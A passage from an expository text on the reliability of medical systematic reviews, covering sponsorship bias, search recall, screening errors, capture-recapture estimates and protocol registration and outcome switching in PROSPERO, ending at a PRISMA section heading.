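"Systematic review" covers everything from a two-year project with a professional librarian to a few weeks' work by someone who needs a publication. In 2006 Anders Jørgensen, Jørgen Hilden and Gøtzsche compared Cochrane reviews with other meta-analyses of the same drugs for the same diseases. Seven of the industry-supported meta-analyses reached a conclusion about the newer drug, and all seven recommended it without reservation. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did so, although the estimated effects were similar on average. The companies' reviewers and Cochrane's had therefore calculated much the same benefit and told readers different things about it. (Gøtzsche ran Cochrane's Nordic centre at the time, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the matched pairs.)

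A follow-up by the same researchers, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, matched the reviews less closely. In that sample, 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The industry-supported ones more often left out details readers need to judge the trials, such as whether the doctors enrolling patients could foresee which treatment each patient would get.

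Sometimes the numerical results differ too. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* reports that meta-analyses were more likely to find favourable results when the company behind a treatment had sponsored them or paid their authors. Sponsors may have influenced the methods, or they may have paid for reviews of treatments they already knew to be good.

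Non-Cochrane reviews also differ from Cochrane reviews when the comparison isn't limited to sponsored ones. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) compared 40 pairs of reviews on heart and circulatory disease, matched by treatment and outcome. Fifteen pairs disagreed. In seven, only one review found a statistically significant effect; in five, the effects pointed in opposite directions; and in three, one effect was at least twice as large as the other. Overall, the non-Cochrane reviews reported larger and less precise effects.

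The paired reviews often included different trials. Of the 344 trials they covered, only 129 appeared in both members of a pair, and two reviews of mechanical chest compression for cardiac arrest had no trial in common. The mismatch is partly innocent, since Useem's group allowed up to five years between the publication dates and the reviewers may have set different eligibility criteria. Still, readers will often be wrong if they assume that a systematic review contains all the relevant evidence.

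*The problems with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Quintana and colleagues, 2023) identifies 67 distinct problems from 485 articles that criticise published systematic reviews. Several are failures of the safeguards that should prevent selective citation. For example, 54 articles criticise reviews for inadequate searches, 64 for lacking a protocol, 48 for having reviewers work alone or without double-checking, and 44 for not explaining why potentially eligible studies were excluded.

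Those counts don't measure how common the problems are, because some of the articles criticise a single review while others analyse thousands, and critics look most often for the faults that existing checklists mention. Uttley and colleagues say they can't estimate how common the problems are, and they still consider systematic reviews the best available tool for bringing evidence together.

A long list of faults also doesn't show that the reviews' answers are wrong. Uttley, Weng and Falzon (2024), in *Yet another problem with systematic reviews*, extended the catalogue to 637 articles and 68 problems. Only 77 of the articles had tested whether a problem changed the results or their interpretation. Of those, 55 concluded that it probably did, though researchers may be more inclined to publish such a test when the fault matters. None of the 637 articles had formally tested the effect of inadequate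 searches, errors in the search strategy or outdated searches, which are the faults most likely to make a review miss relevant studies.

In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who also co-wrote the mega-trial comparison, was much harsher about the typical systematic review. He calculated that the number of meta-analyses published each year grew about 27-fold between 1991 and 2014, while the number of all articles in the medical database PubMed grew about two and a half times. Many of the new reviews repeated others, and some topics had more than 20. He roughly estimated that only about 3% of meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful. That estimate is partly a matter of opinion, but others have found similar duplication. In an analysis that Uttley and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of 144 systematic reviews on blood clots in the veins were unnecessary repeats.

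When several systematic reviews cover the same question, authors can cite selectively by picking a favourable meta-analysis instead of a favourable trial, and it will look like the whole of the evidence. Useem and colleagues found that when one review in a pair reported an effect at least twice as large as the other's, it was cited more often, although only three pairs differed by that much. In reviews on alcohol and heart disease, authors who had previously received industry money reported that drinking was protective, while the others reached mixed conclusions. Those with industry money also published in general medical journals, which other authors cite much more often.

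### The defence of narrative reviews

Trisha Greenhalgh criticised expert reviewers in 1997, but in a 2018 essay with Sally Thorne and Kirsti Malterud she defended narrative reviews, arguing that it is a mistake to rank systematic reviews above them. The three accept that a systematic review suits a narrow question that more data can settle, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. But many questions call for interpretation. To explain why a sensible health programme keeps failing, a reviewer needs to draw on history, theory and different kinds of research, and interpret them together. Strict eligibility criteria would exclude most of that material. They regard choosing sources with a purpose as part of the scholarship, and argue that a long search does not guarantee careful thought.

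This argument is convincing for the questions they have in mind. A meta-analyst can't pool explanations, and the faults in Uttley's catalogue show that reviewers can follow a procedure without thinking. But the argument is much less convincing as a defence of narrative reviews of whether a treatment works. The reviewers who recommended mite barriers and fat-controlled diets also chose their sources with a purpose. Their readers couldn't tell whether the reference lists reflected good judgement or one-sided selection, and an author's expertise doesn't solve that problem.

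Others who value narrative reviews make about the same distinction. *SANRA*, an article that introduces a scale for rating the quality of narrative reviews, calls it desirable for good ones to keep an important role in medicine, but accepts that their quality varies widely and that systematic reviews are superior for specific questions. Thomas-Odenthal and colleagues go further and suggest that journal editors reconsider publishing narrative reviews before meta-analyses are available. Their data give this some support, even when the systematic reviews are bad. They rated all but three of the 26 systematic reviews and meta-analyses on diet and depression "critically low" in quality, the bottom grade on a standard checklist, yet only one of the 26 overstated the evidence as strongly as a third of the narrative reviews did. Their suggestion would work well for reviews of whether diet treats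 depression, but would make less sense for an article on why psychiatrists became interested in diet.

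## How much of the relevant evidence does an exhaustive search find?

A systematic review can correct selective citation only if its search finds the studies that other authors leave out. To estimate a search's recall, researchers use every available method to list the relevant studies, then check how much of that list the search finds. These estimates are somewhat too high, because the list omits any study that every method missed.

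### Building the search

In the invented review of text-message reminders for dental appointments, the searcher, ideally a librarian, breaks the question into concepts. Here they are text messages and dental care. For each one the searcher lists the words that authors might use, along with the database's own subject headings. In MEDLINE, the main database of the US National Library of Medicine, indexers assign these headings from a fixed vocabulary called MeSH. A paper on "SMS prompts" and another on "mobile phone reminders" can then share the heading Text Messaging. A simple search in PubMed, the free website that gives access to MEDLINE, might be:

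`(text messag* OR SMS OR reminder* OR Text Messaging[mesh]) AND (dental OR dentist* OR orthodont* OR Dental Care[mesh])`

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "dentist*" also finds "dentistry". OR collects the synonyms for one concept, and AND keeps only the records that match both concepts. The searcher could add a third group of words for attendance, but would then miss any trial whose abstract doesn't mention attendance. Headings and ordinary words each find papers that the other misses, since indexers make mistakes and the newest papers often have no headings yet.

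The searcher then rewrites the search for other databases, which have different headings and commands. Trial registers, where investigators record their trials, can reveal studies that nobody published. Reviewers may also search journals issue by issue, follow up reference lists and write to researchers, whose replies can also settle whether a study qualifies. In *Identifying relevant studies for systematic reviews*, Dickersin, Scherer and Lefebvre (1994) assembled 236 randomised trials in vision research published in 1988. They had to ask the authors to confirm that 25 of these were randomised, and they never found out whether another 37 papers reported randomised trials.

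### What the databases find

Dickersin and her colleagues used those 236 trials to test MEDLINE. Their first search returned 219 records, of which 105 were eligible trials. They then drew on the wording and indexing of the known trials to write a broader search, which returned 1,520 records and 193 trials. Recall rose from 44% to 82%, while precision fell from 48% to 13%. The broader search also found eight trials that both the first search and the people reading the journals had missed.

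A combined analysis of tests in several fields showed that MEDLINE searches found on average 51% of all known trials and 77% of those in journals that MEDLINE covered. The researchers attributed the missed trials in covered journals mainly to poor indexing. MeSH, MEDLINE's indexing vocabulary, had no heading for randomisation until 1978, and indexers still applied the newer headings inconsistently.

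Indexing has improved since then, and reviewers now search more databases. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) examined 58 reviews for which Bramer, an experienced librarian in Rotterdam, had run the searches and kept the results. Of the 1,830 papers included in the reviews, database searches had found 1,746, and the reviewers had found the other 84 in other ways. Bramer's team measured recall against the 1,746. The table adds recall against all 1,830, which is lower.

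| Databases searched | Included papers found | Recall against 1,746 | Recall against 1,830 | Records returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | 1,375 | 78.8% | 75.1% | 56,340 |
| Embase | 1,500 | 85.9% | 82.0% | 85,521 |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 1,621 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 100,444 |
| Those two and Google Scholar | 1,674 | 95.9% | 91.5% | 106,334 |
| Those three and Web of Science | 1,716 | 98.3% | 93.8% | 125,257 |

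Embase is a subscription database with many European journals. The version Bramer used also contained MEDLINE's records, but searching MEDLINE separately still found more papers, probably because the two databases index the same paper differently. Google Scholar helped because it searches the full text of articles, although Bramer took only the first 100 or 200 results.

These totals combine reviews with very different results. In the worst case, Embase and MEDLINE together found only two-thirds of a review's papers. The databases that Cochrane recommends for randomised trials missed two of the 11 papers in a review of meditation and relaxation, including one in the *Indian Journal of Positive Psychology*.

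Bramer and his colleagues also looked up which databases 200 recent reviews had used and estimated that about 60% of them had probably missed more than 5% of the papers that database searches could find. The estimate assumes that the reviewers searched as well as Bramer does, so the true share may be higher.

A search can also miss papers that the database contains. *An assessment of the efficacy of searching in biomedical databases beyond MEDLINE* looked at a review on closing hospital wards to control outbreaks. MEDLINE contained 93 of the review's 97 papers, but the search had retrieved only 80 of them. Studies that only check whether a database contains the relevant papers therefore overestimate how many a reviewer would find there.

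### Following citations and asking people

Database searches work best when authors use predictable words for what they studied. In *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005) traced the origins of 495 sources in a review of how new ways of working spread through health services. The subject spanned 13 research traditions, each with its own vocabulary. Only 30% of the sources came from the database and hand searches set out in the protocol. Another 51% came from "snowballing" (following citations from one paper to another), and 24% from what the team and their contacts already knew, with some sources found by more than one route.

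Database searching took about 40 minutes per useful paper, citation tracking (looking up later papers that cited a known one) took about 15 minutes, and hand searching took nine hours. The comparison favours citation tracking because it leaves out the time the team had already spent finding good papers to start from. A paper counted as useful if the team chose to cite it, which is a looser test than meeting fixed eligibility criteria.

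Reviewers who work backwards through reference lists inherit any selective citation in them. Working forwards, by searching for papers that cite a well-known trial, is safer because it can find a later negative trial that nobody cites, if that trial cites the well-known one. This won't always work, since half the trial reports that Robinson and Goodman studied cited no more than two earlier trials.

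The value of asking experts also varies a great deal. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health* reports that emails to experts added little to one earlier review, on promoting walking and cycling, but that experts supplied 70% of the items in another, on behaviour-change programmes, which covered only work outside ordinary journals.

### How searches fail

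Many searches contain simple mistakes. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked 137 PubMed searches from reviews published in January 2018. They found at least one error in 92.7% of the searches, and an error that could reduce recall in 78.1%. Synonyms were missing from 54% of them and word variants from about half. Only two searches misused AND or OR.

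Some errors are hard to spot without knowing how the database works. In PubMed at the time, an asterisk inside quotation marks had no effect, so a search for "dental appointment*" would have missed papers that mentioned only "dental appointments". Reviews in the Cochrane Library were not much better, with errors in 90.5% of their MEDLINE searches, according to an earlier study that Salvador-Oliván and his colleagues cite.

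These studies counted search errors but did not measure how many papers were missed as a result. A search that omits a synonym may still find the relevant paper through another word or database. On the other hand, Salvador-Oliván's team could check only reviews that printed a complete PubMed search, and had to exclude 205 others that gave just the concepts or a list of terms.

Other researchers tried to rerun the 453 database searches in a random sample of 100 systematic reviews that MEDLINE listed in November 2021. They could reproduce only 47 (10.4%) to within 10% of the original number of records. For six searches, the new count differed from the old one by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews gave enough detail to reproduce all its searches. Most reports omitted at least one of six basic items in an extension of the PRISMA reporting checklist, such as the search date or the full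 list of terms. A search that nobody can repeat may still have been good, but readers can't find out what it missed.

Even a flawless search can miss studies because of their results. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) point out in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias in systematic reviews* that abstracts concentrate on positive findings, while database searches usually cover only titles, abstracts and keywords. Suppose a study tests ten pollutants for a link with asthma, finds a link for one, and names only that one in the abstract. A reviewer searching for any of the other nine will probably miss the study and its negative result. A broader search for "pollutants" and "asthma" would find it, but would also return many more records to read.

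The same research group made a more ordinary mistake in its review of citation bias, missing both Gøtzsche's 1987 study and his later one on dust-mite reviews. Duyx and colleagues wrote that they had brought together "all available evidence". Both of Gøtzsche's papers have "reference bias" in their titles, and when he entered one of the review's own search terms in PubMed in 2021, it retrieved both. The reviewers also said they had checked the reference lists of the included studies, three of which cite the 1987 paper.

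Gøtzsche did not rerun the original searches of Web of Science and Medline, so we can't be sure at what stage the papers were missed. Since the search term works, someone may have discarded the records afterwards. The reviewers probably didn't leave the papers out because of their results, since both papers found bias towards positive studies, as the review did. But a published protocol, two databases and a check of reference lists did not prevent the mistake. Gøtzsche caught it because he had written one of the missing papers and co-written the other.

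### One screener or two

Screeners can wrongly exclude relevant studies that a search has found. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, cite a randomised trial in which 280 people screened abstracts on Cochrane's crowdsourcing site. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while two screeners working independently missed about 3%. Two screeners also let through more of the irrelevant records, 31% compared with 21% for one.

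If the two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same study only 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. The higher observed figure suggests that some abstracts mislead almost everyone. In a review that Affengruber's team examined, two screeners wrongly rejected 11 of 134 eligible papers. All 11 had uninformative titles and abstracts, and the reviewers recovered them from the reference lists of other included papers.

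Professional reviewers do better than a crowd. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 cases in which one person's decisions could be compared with those of a pair. The single screener missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range from none to 58%. The median was 3% for experienced screeners and 13% for less experienced ones, though only nine people did the screening. Researchers reran the meta-analyses for seven of the screenings without the missed studies, and the findings changed substantially in three. The same less experienced person had done all three, and had missed 11 of the 19 studies in one of them.

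Even experienced people disagree about what a review's criteria mean. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) asked three researchers to rescreen 800 records sampled from 23 Cochrane reviews. The best of the three found 77.5% of the records the original reviewers had included. Some of the rest may have been judgement calls or cases the original reviewers settled by reading the full paper.

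The proportions of relevant studies kept at each stage multiply. If a search finds 90% of the relevant studies and the screeners keep 95% of those, the review includes 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all relevant studies.

### Estimating how many studies are missing

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the method to literature searches. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant studies, another finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The first search found 24 of the second search's 30 studies, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant studies, then its 40 studies are 80% of the total, so the total is 50. In general,

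estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different studies, so their joint recall is 46/50, or 92%.

The calculation assumes that a study missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second, but real searches often miss the same obscure reports. If another 20 studies exist in journals that neither database covers, the true total is 70 and the recall only 66%, but the formula still gives a total of 50. Such estimates therefore tend to be too optimistic, especially when both searches use similar words or sources.

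The method works better when the searches are very different. *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction*, a plan for a review of how people use forests when they expect a new policy, reports a test on 24 papers that the reviewers already knew. A database search found 12 of them and citation chasing found 17. Nine papers appeared in both searches, so together they found 20. The formula gives 12 × 17 ÷ 9, or about 23, close to the true 24. Of the four papers that both searches missed, two were in no bibliographic database and two did not mention the subject in their titles or abstracts.

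Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) explored whether reviewers could stop searching when the estimated number of missing papers is low, but concluded that the idea needed more study. One difficulty is that the estimate depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports that two analyses of the same review on blocked bile-duct stents estimated 82 and 127 missing papers. For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188.

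Reviewers can also check a sample of the records they rejected. Suppose they have found 20 relevant studies and rejected 3,000 records. They reread a random 300 of the rejected records more carefully and find nothing relevant. If 1% of the rejected records were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would still be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the sample can't rule out that about 1% of the rejected records are relevant. That would mean the reviewers had missed 30 studies and found only 20 of 50, a recall of 40%.

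This is close to the worst case that fits the sample, and the actual recall is probably much higher. But to be equally confident that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to reread about 1,200 of the 3,000 records without finding a relevant one. The check also applies only to records that the search returned, so it can't detect studies the search missed.

### When to stop screening

Reviewers traditionally screen every record. Software can now rank the records by likely relevance and update the ranking as reviewers include or exclude them. Most of the relevant studies then come up early, which makes it tempting to stop before screening the rest.

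A common rule is to stop screening after a long run of irrelevant records, such as 100 in a row. The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss many relevant studies. If 30 relevant studies remain among 3,000 records in random order, the chance that the next 100 are all irrelevant is about 36%. Using software to rank the records by likely relevance doesn't solve this, because the remaining relevant studies may be ones with unusual wording that the software ranked near the bottom.

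Lawyers have developed more formal rules. In a lawsuit, one side may have to go through millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, and courts generally expect a reasonable and proportionate search, not a perfect one. Legal teams often sample the discarded documents, as in the check above. In another approach, the target method, reviewers first read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones, which serve as targets. They then work through the ranked collection until they have reached all ten. If they had found only 70% of the relevant documents by then, the chance that these included all ten targets would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. They can therefore be fairly confident that recall is above 70%.

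The target method works better for collections with thousands of relevant documents than for most systematic reviews. With 20 relevant studies among 3,020 records, reviewers would have to read nearly half the records at random to find ten targets. A recall of 70% would also miss three trials in a review of ten, though it may be acceptable in a dispute over emails.

### Is the extra searching worth it?

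In Bramer's data, returns diminish quickly as databases are added. Adding MEDLINE to Embase brought in 14,923 more records and 121 more included papers, or about 123 records per paper. Adding Web of Science last brought in 18,923 more records but only 42 more papers, or about 450 records per paper. At half a minute per record, two screeners would spend a combined seven and a half hours for each paper that Web of Science added.

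Critics of exhaustive searching argue that the extra papers it finds seldom matter. Bramer and colleagues cite two studies which concluded that searching databases other than MEDLINE did not change the results of reviews. Bramer's team did not test whether the papers in their own study would have changed any conclusions. Greenhalgh and Peacock report that in Cochrane reviews of treatments, searching 26 databases beyond the standard four found only 2.4% more trials.

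Reviewers can test directly whether hard-to-find studies affect a particular review by removing them and repeating the meta-analysis. Royle and Waugh (2005) did this to test a short search in *A simplified search strategy for identifying randomised controlled trials for systematic reviews*. The effect depends on which studies are missing. The four invented trials of dental reminders gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.07). A search that missed any one of them would have a recall of 75%. Without trial A, which was small and strongly positive, the odds ratio would have been 0.87 (0.65 to 1.16), leaving the conclusion unchanged. Without trial D, the largest, which found no effect, it would have been 0.65 (0.43 to 0.97), and the reviewers would have reported a significant benefit.

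Large trials are usually the easiest to find, which is probably why extra databases rarely change the results of drug reviews. The case for extensive searching is stronger when there are only a few small studies, or when a subject has no settled vocabulary, as Greenhalgh and Peacock found.

If the aim is to prevent selective citation, missing the negative trials is worse than missing a few trials at random. After searching the main databases, reviewers may therefore gain more from trial registers, forward citation tracking and a second screener than from another general database. Registers can list a trial before anyone knows its result.

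## Does registering a protocol stop reviewers from choosing their answer?

Investigators can register a trial before anyone knows its result, but systematic reviewers work with already published studies and often know the main ones well. A reviewer who knows how each trial came out can write eligibility criteria that admit only the favourable ones, and then apply those criteria without exception.

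This could easily happen with the invented trials of text-message reminders. Trial D, the largest, found no effect. Suppose it sent its messages a week before the appointment, while the other three trials sent theirs the day before.

| Eligibility criterion | Trials included | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text-message reminder | A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.07 |
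| Message sent within two days of the appointment | A, B, C | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| Larger trials only | C, D | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.26 |

Applying the second rule shows a significant benefit, and applying the third shows almost none. Both rules are easy to defend, since patients may forget a message that comes a week early, and small trials often exaggerate benefits. There were also good reasons for the minimum dose that Pauling's defenders applied to the vitamin C trials, but it had the same weakness, because the people who chose it already knew the results.

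Reviewers can similarly choose among outcomes. If a treatment does nothing, the chance that a pooled result shows a significant benefit is 2.5%. With five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure, but each can also be measured in several ways. In Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses* (2014), Matthew Page and colleagues give the example of a study that measures pain on three scales at four time points, which leaves a reviewer twelve results to choose from.

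An experimenter who registers a plan before recruiting anyone can't have fitted it to the results. Reviewers may have read every important trial before they register, so the registration date shows only that they had written their rules by then. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* (2023) claims only that careful planning may reduce the influence of what reviewers already know.

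### What reviewers commit themselves to

A protocol defines the review's question by fixing the population, the intervention, the comparison, the outcomes and the types of study. In the dental review, the primary outcome, which counts most towards the conclusion, would be attendance, and a secondary outcome might be patients' complaints about the messages. The protocol also sets out the search, the data to extract, the method for judging risk of bias and the planned statistical analysis.

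A registered protocol has to be specific to be useful, because a team that lists only "attendance" as its outcome can still choose the time point. Booth (2020), in *Systematic review protocol registration and reporting guidelines*, cites a check of 150 registered reviews from 2017. In 44 of them, the entry gave the general subject of the primary outcome but no details such as its timing.

### What PROSPERO records, and what nobody checks

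When *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* appeared in 2012, only about half of all reviews reported working from a protocol. The University of York had launched PROSPERO, a free public register of review protocols, on 11 February 2011. Alison Booth, who led its development, consulted 200 experts about what it should contain, and they settled on 22 required fields and 18 optional ones. *Guide to PROSPERO Registration* (Senarathne, 2025) goes through the July 2025 form field by field. The form covers the eligibility criteria, databases, outcomes and plan for synthesis, as well as similar reviews already in PROSPERO and the stage the review has reached. Teams can amend their entries, but the earlier versions stay visible.

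PROSPERO published 359 records in its first year. According to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025), it published 6,458 in November 2024. By March 2025 it held more than 325,000 records.

PROSPERO's *Inclusion criteria*, as of late 2025, require a team to have a full protocol and to register before it starts extracting data. The rule was looser until October 2019. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* (2012) explains that a team could register at any time until it had finished extraction, by which point it would have collected every result. The current rule still lets reviewers search, screen and read the full papers before registering. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2025) advises them to register before screening.

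Booth explains that PROSPERO's administrators are not methodologists. They checked entries only for "sense", and nobody assessed whether the methods were complete or appropriate. Since the March 2025 redesign, described in the University of York's *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025), PROSPERO has published each entry automatically once all its authors have checked and approved it.

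Many registry entries lack detail. Booth and her colleagues compared 433 entries from 2018 with PRISMA-P, a checklist of what a protocol should report, and found 53% of the recommended details. Information on outcome measures, risk of bias and statistical analysis was often missing. A full protocol would fill these gaps, but 91 of the 96 registered reviews in an earlier study had no protocol published in a journal.

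Some reviewers treat registration as a formality. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions* (2026) looked at 38 reviews from North Africa, of which 19 reported a PROSPERO registration. Two gave wrong registration numbers, and a third used the registration of a different review by researchers in another country. *Clinical efficacy and safety of medicines procured through China's national volume-based procurement*, a review from October 2026, has an entry created through PROSPERO's training route, and PROSPERO's search doesn't return such entries. Its authors ran their first searches two days before registering and wrote no separate protocol. They disclose all of this, so readers can take it into account.

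### How often reviews depart from their protocols

In an early comparison of 47 Cochrane reviews from 2000 with their protocols, 43 reviews had a major change to at least one section. Some teams had narrowed the types of participants or added outcomes, either of which could alter the answer. The comparison did not establish why they made these changes.

Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their protocols and found that the outcomes differed in 64. In 48 of these, the change affected a primary outcome. The researchers asked the lead authors why, and 28 could remember. Eight of the 28 had changed a primary outcome after reading the trials' results, and none of the eight said so in the review. For the other 20 of the 48 reviews, the lead author either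 didn't reply or couldn't remember. Even if everyone who answered was accurate, the share of the 48 reviews in which a primary outcome was changed after reading the results could be anywhere from 17% to 58%.

Tricco, Cogo and colleagues (2016), in *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*, made a similar comparison for reviews registered in PROSPERO. Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, looked at both kinds of review and counted changes to any of the five elements that define the question.

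| Study | Reviews | Reviews with a change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkham and colleagues | 288 Cochrane, 2006–2007 | 22% (any outcome) | 4 of 64 changed reviews gave a reason |
| Tricco and colleagues | 96 in PROSPERO, mostly 2012–2013 | 32% (primary outcome) | 1 of 31 changed reviews gave a reason |
| Siebert and colleagues | 97 Cochrane, 2018 | 55% (any of the five elements) | authors reported 62 of 108 changes |
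| Siebert and colleagues | 97 in PROSPERO, 2018 | 67% (any of the five elements) | authors reported 5 of 119 changes |

Siebert's team counted more kinds of change, so the higher percentages for 2018 don't mean that reviewers had become less faithful to their protocols. Many of the changes were minor, such as a clearer definition of an outcome. But the team rated 35 changes in the Cochrane reviews and 46 in the PROSPERO reviews as major, such as a new comparison treatment or a different primary outcome. The PROSPERO reviewers disclosed two of their 46.

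Newer figures vary with the field and the method of counting. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026), on a form of light therapy, found discrepancies in only 29 of 129 registered reviews. Fourteen of these had searched extra databases, which is a minor fault at most, and only six reviews had major changes. A larger study of 350 Cochrane reviews, summarised in the NHS's *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*, found that outcomes had changed in 150. It judged 35 of those to be at high risk of bias, a tenth of all the reviews.

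In Kirkham's sample, 14 of the 26 meta-analyses of added or promoted outcomes were significant (54%), compared with 67 of 206 for unchanged outcomes (33%), a ratio of 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). Some reviewers may have promoted outcomes whose results looked best. Others may have promoted an outcome because most of the trials reported it, and an outcome with more data is more likely to reach significance if the treatment works.

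Later results are inconclusive. When Page's team at Cochrane combined Kirkham's figures with those of a second study, the ratio fell to 1.43 (0.71 to 2.85). Tricco and colleagues estimated that reviewers were 2.14 times as likely (0.53 to 8.63) to add or promote an outcome when its result was favourable and significant. They reported no evidence of bias, but the interval is too wide to rule bias out. Only six of their reviews had added a primary outcome, and six had promoted one.

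Selective reporting is much clearer in abstracts. In a study of 182 reviews that Page's team included, reviewers were 2.66 times as likely to report a primary outcome completely in the abstract if it was significant (1.81 to 3.90). Reviewers could follow their protocol exactly and still do this, and many readers read only the abstract.

### Acceptable changes

Reviewers sometimes have good reason to change a protocol, since they can't foresee everything and following a flawed plan would produce a bad review. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2009) lists some legitimate changes, such as searching a longer period or broadening criteria that proved too narrow. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of the causes of disease, allows reviewers to adapt the protocol to the number and type of studies they find, but not to the studies' results.

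*Effect Modification by Acute Coronary Syndrome Prevalence on Non-Invasive Ventilation Efficacy*, a 2026 review of breathing support for patients with fluid on the lungs, departed from its original plan in two ways but mostly justified the changes. The reviewers had planned to study patients having a particular heart procedure, but preliminary searches found only three such studies. They widened the question before formal screening and amended the PROSPERO entry before extracting any data. They also dropped two databases they had promised to search, arguing that all 14 included trials were in other databases. That argument is weaker, because it doesn't show whether the dropped databases contained other eligible trials.

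Readers usually have to take the reviewers' word for what they knew and when. Three small studies are quick to read, and a team that is disappointed by their results can give the same reason for widening the question as a team that found too few studies. Knowing who proposed a change doesn't show whether the results influenced it either. Seven of Kirkham's 28 lead authors said that editors or peer reviewers had recommended the change, and his team did not count these changes as potentially biased. But a peer reviewer who asks for a different outcome after reading the finished manuscript has also seen the results.

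Disclosing changes to a protocol helps even when the motive for them is unclear, because readers can then ask for the original analysis. In 2025 a review of face masks received a published correction after critics noticed that its authors had edited their PROSPERO entry once a journal had accepted the paper. An outside reviewer found the edits justified but said that the authors should have acknowledged them.

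### Does registration make reviews better?

Reviews with a registered protocol tend to score higher on quality checklists. *Methodological quality and reporting standards in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (2021) found that registered reviews of exercise followed more of the recommended practices. It also describes an earlier comparison of 150 health care reviews, in which the registered ones scored significantly higher on AMSTAR, a widely used checklist for systematic review methods. They also scored higher on completeness of reporting, but that difference could have been due to chance.

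Registered reviews score higher on AMSTAR partly because the checklist gives credit for having a protocol. Careful teams are also more likely to register, and Booth suspects that PROSPERO's early users were unusually attentive to methods. The British government's health research funder requires registration for the reviews it funds, so registered reviews may also have more money to pay for a librarian and a statistician. Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2021) ran a regression analysis on diabetes reviews in *Association Between Prospective Registration and Quality of Systematic Reviews*. This kind of analysis can adjust for recorded differences, such as funding, but not for how conscientious a team is.

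It is hard to tell whether registered teams choose their results less often, because an unregistered review usually has no public plan to check it against. An experimenter could get around this by collecting a protocol from every team and publishing a random half of them. The nearest evidence, a 2017 study of 284 reviews cited by Booth, is much weaker. It found no significant association between registration and selective reporting of outcomes, but only 60 of the reviews were registered, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

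A public protocol can deter selective changes only if reviewers expect someone to read it. Booth reports that researchers who examined health journals' instructions to peer reviewers in 2012 found none that encouraged a comparison with the protocol or registration. Cochrane has required authors to disclose changes since 2008, but the requirement seems to have done little at first. *Discrepancies in Outcome Reporting Exist Between Protocols and Published Oral Health Cochrane Systematic Reviews* (2015) found that review authors had declared only 14.5% of the changes. In September 2013 Cochrane's central editors began checking that new reviews documented and justified their changes, and by 2018 authors were disclosing 57% of them.

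Those two percentages come from different samples, so the checks may not explain all of the rise. But both groups in Siebert and colleagues' study had public protocols, and the group without Cochrane's editors disclosed 4% of its changes. Registration alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, and much of it is probably due to editors comparing the review with its protocol.

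## What does PRISMA require, and has it improved reviews?

Editors can compare a review with its protocol only if the reviewers have reported what they did. The main standard for such reports is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), which consists of a checklist and a flow diagram. Almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed its 2009 version by the time a revision, PRISMA 2020, came out in 2021. Reviewers have to follow PRISMA only if a journal or funder requires it.

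### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

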